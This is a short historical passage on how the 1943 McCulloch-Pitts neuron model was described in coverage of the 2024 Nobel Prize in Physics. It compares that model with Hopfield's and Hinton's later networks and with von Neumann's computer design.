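McCulloch and Pitts returned to the news in 2024, when John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) names McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model as a starting point for later research and describes its neuron as forming a weighted sum of two-valued signals. This description leaves out the inhibitory veto and could lead readers to think the weights were adjustable.

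In his 1982 paper on networks that store memories, Hopfield gave each unit two states and cited McCulloch and Pitts for the idea. His weights, however, were real numbers that could be negative, and he set them with a rule like Hebb's. Hinton's Boltzmann machine of the 1980s also had two-valued units, but each fired with a probability given by the logistic curve.

Newspapers and magazines also covered work older than the prizewinners' own. Discover's *Nobel Prize in Physics Spotlights Key Breakthroughs in AI Revolution* traces artificial neural networks to studies of living brains and begins with the 1943 model. Ynetnews' *This is what machine learning and artificial neural networks do* also traces von Neumann's 1945 computer design to two ideas, one from McCulloch and Pitts and the other Turing's universal machine, although von Neumann cited only McCulloch and Pitts.
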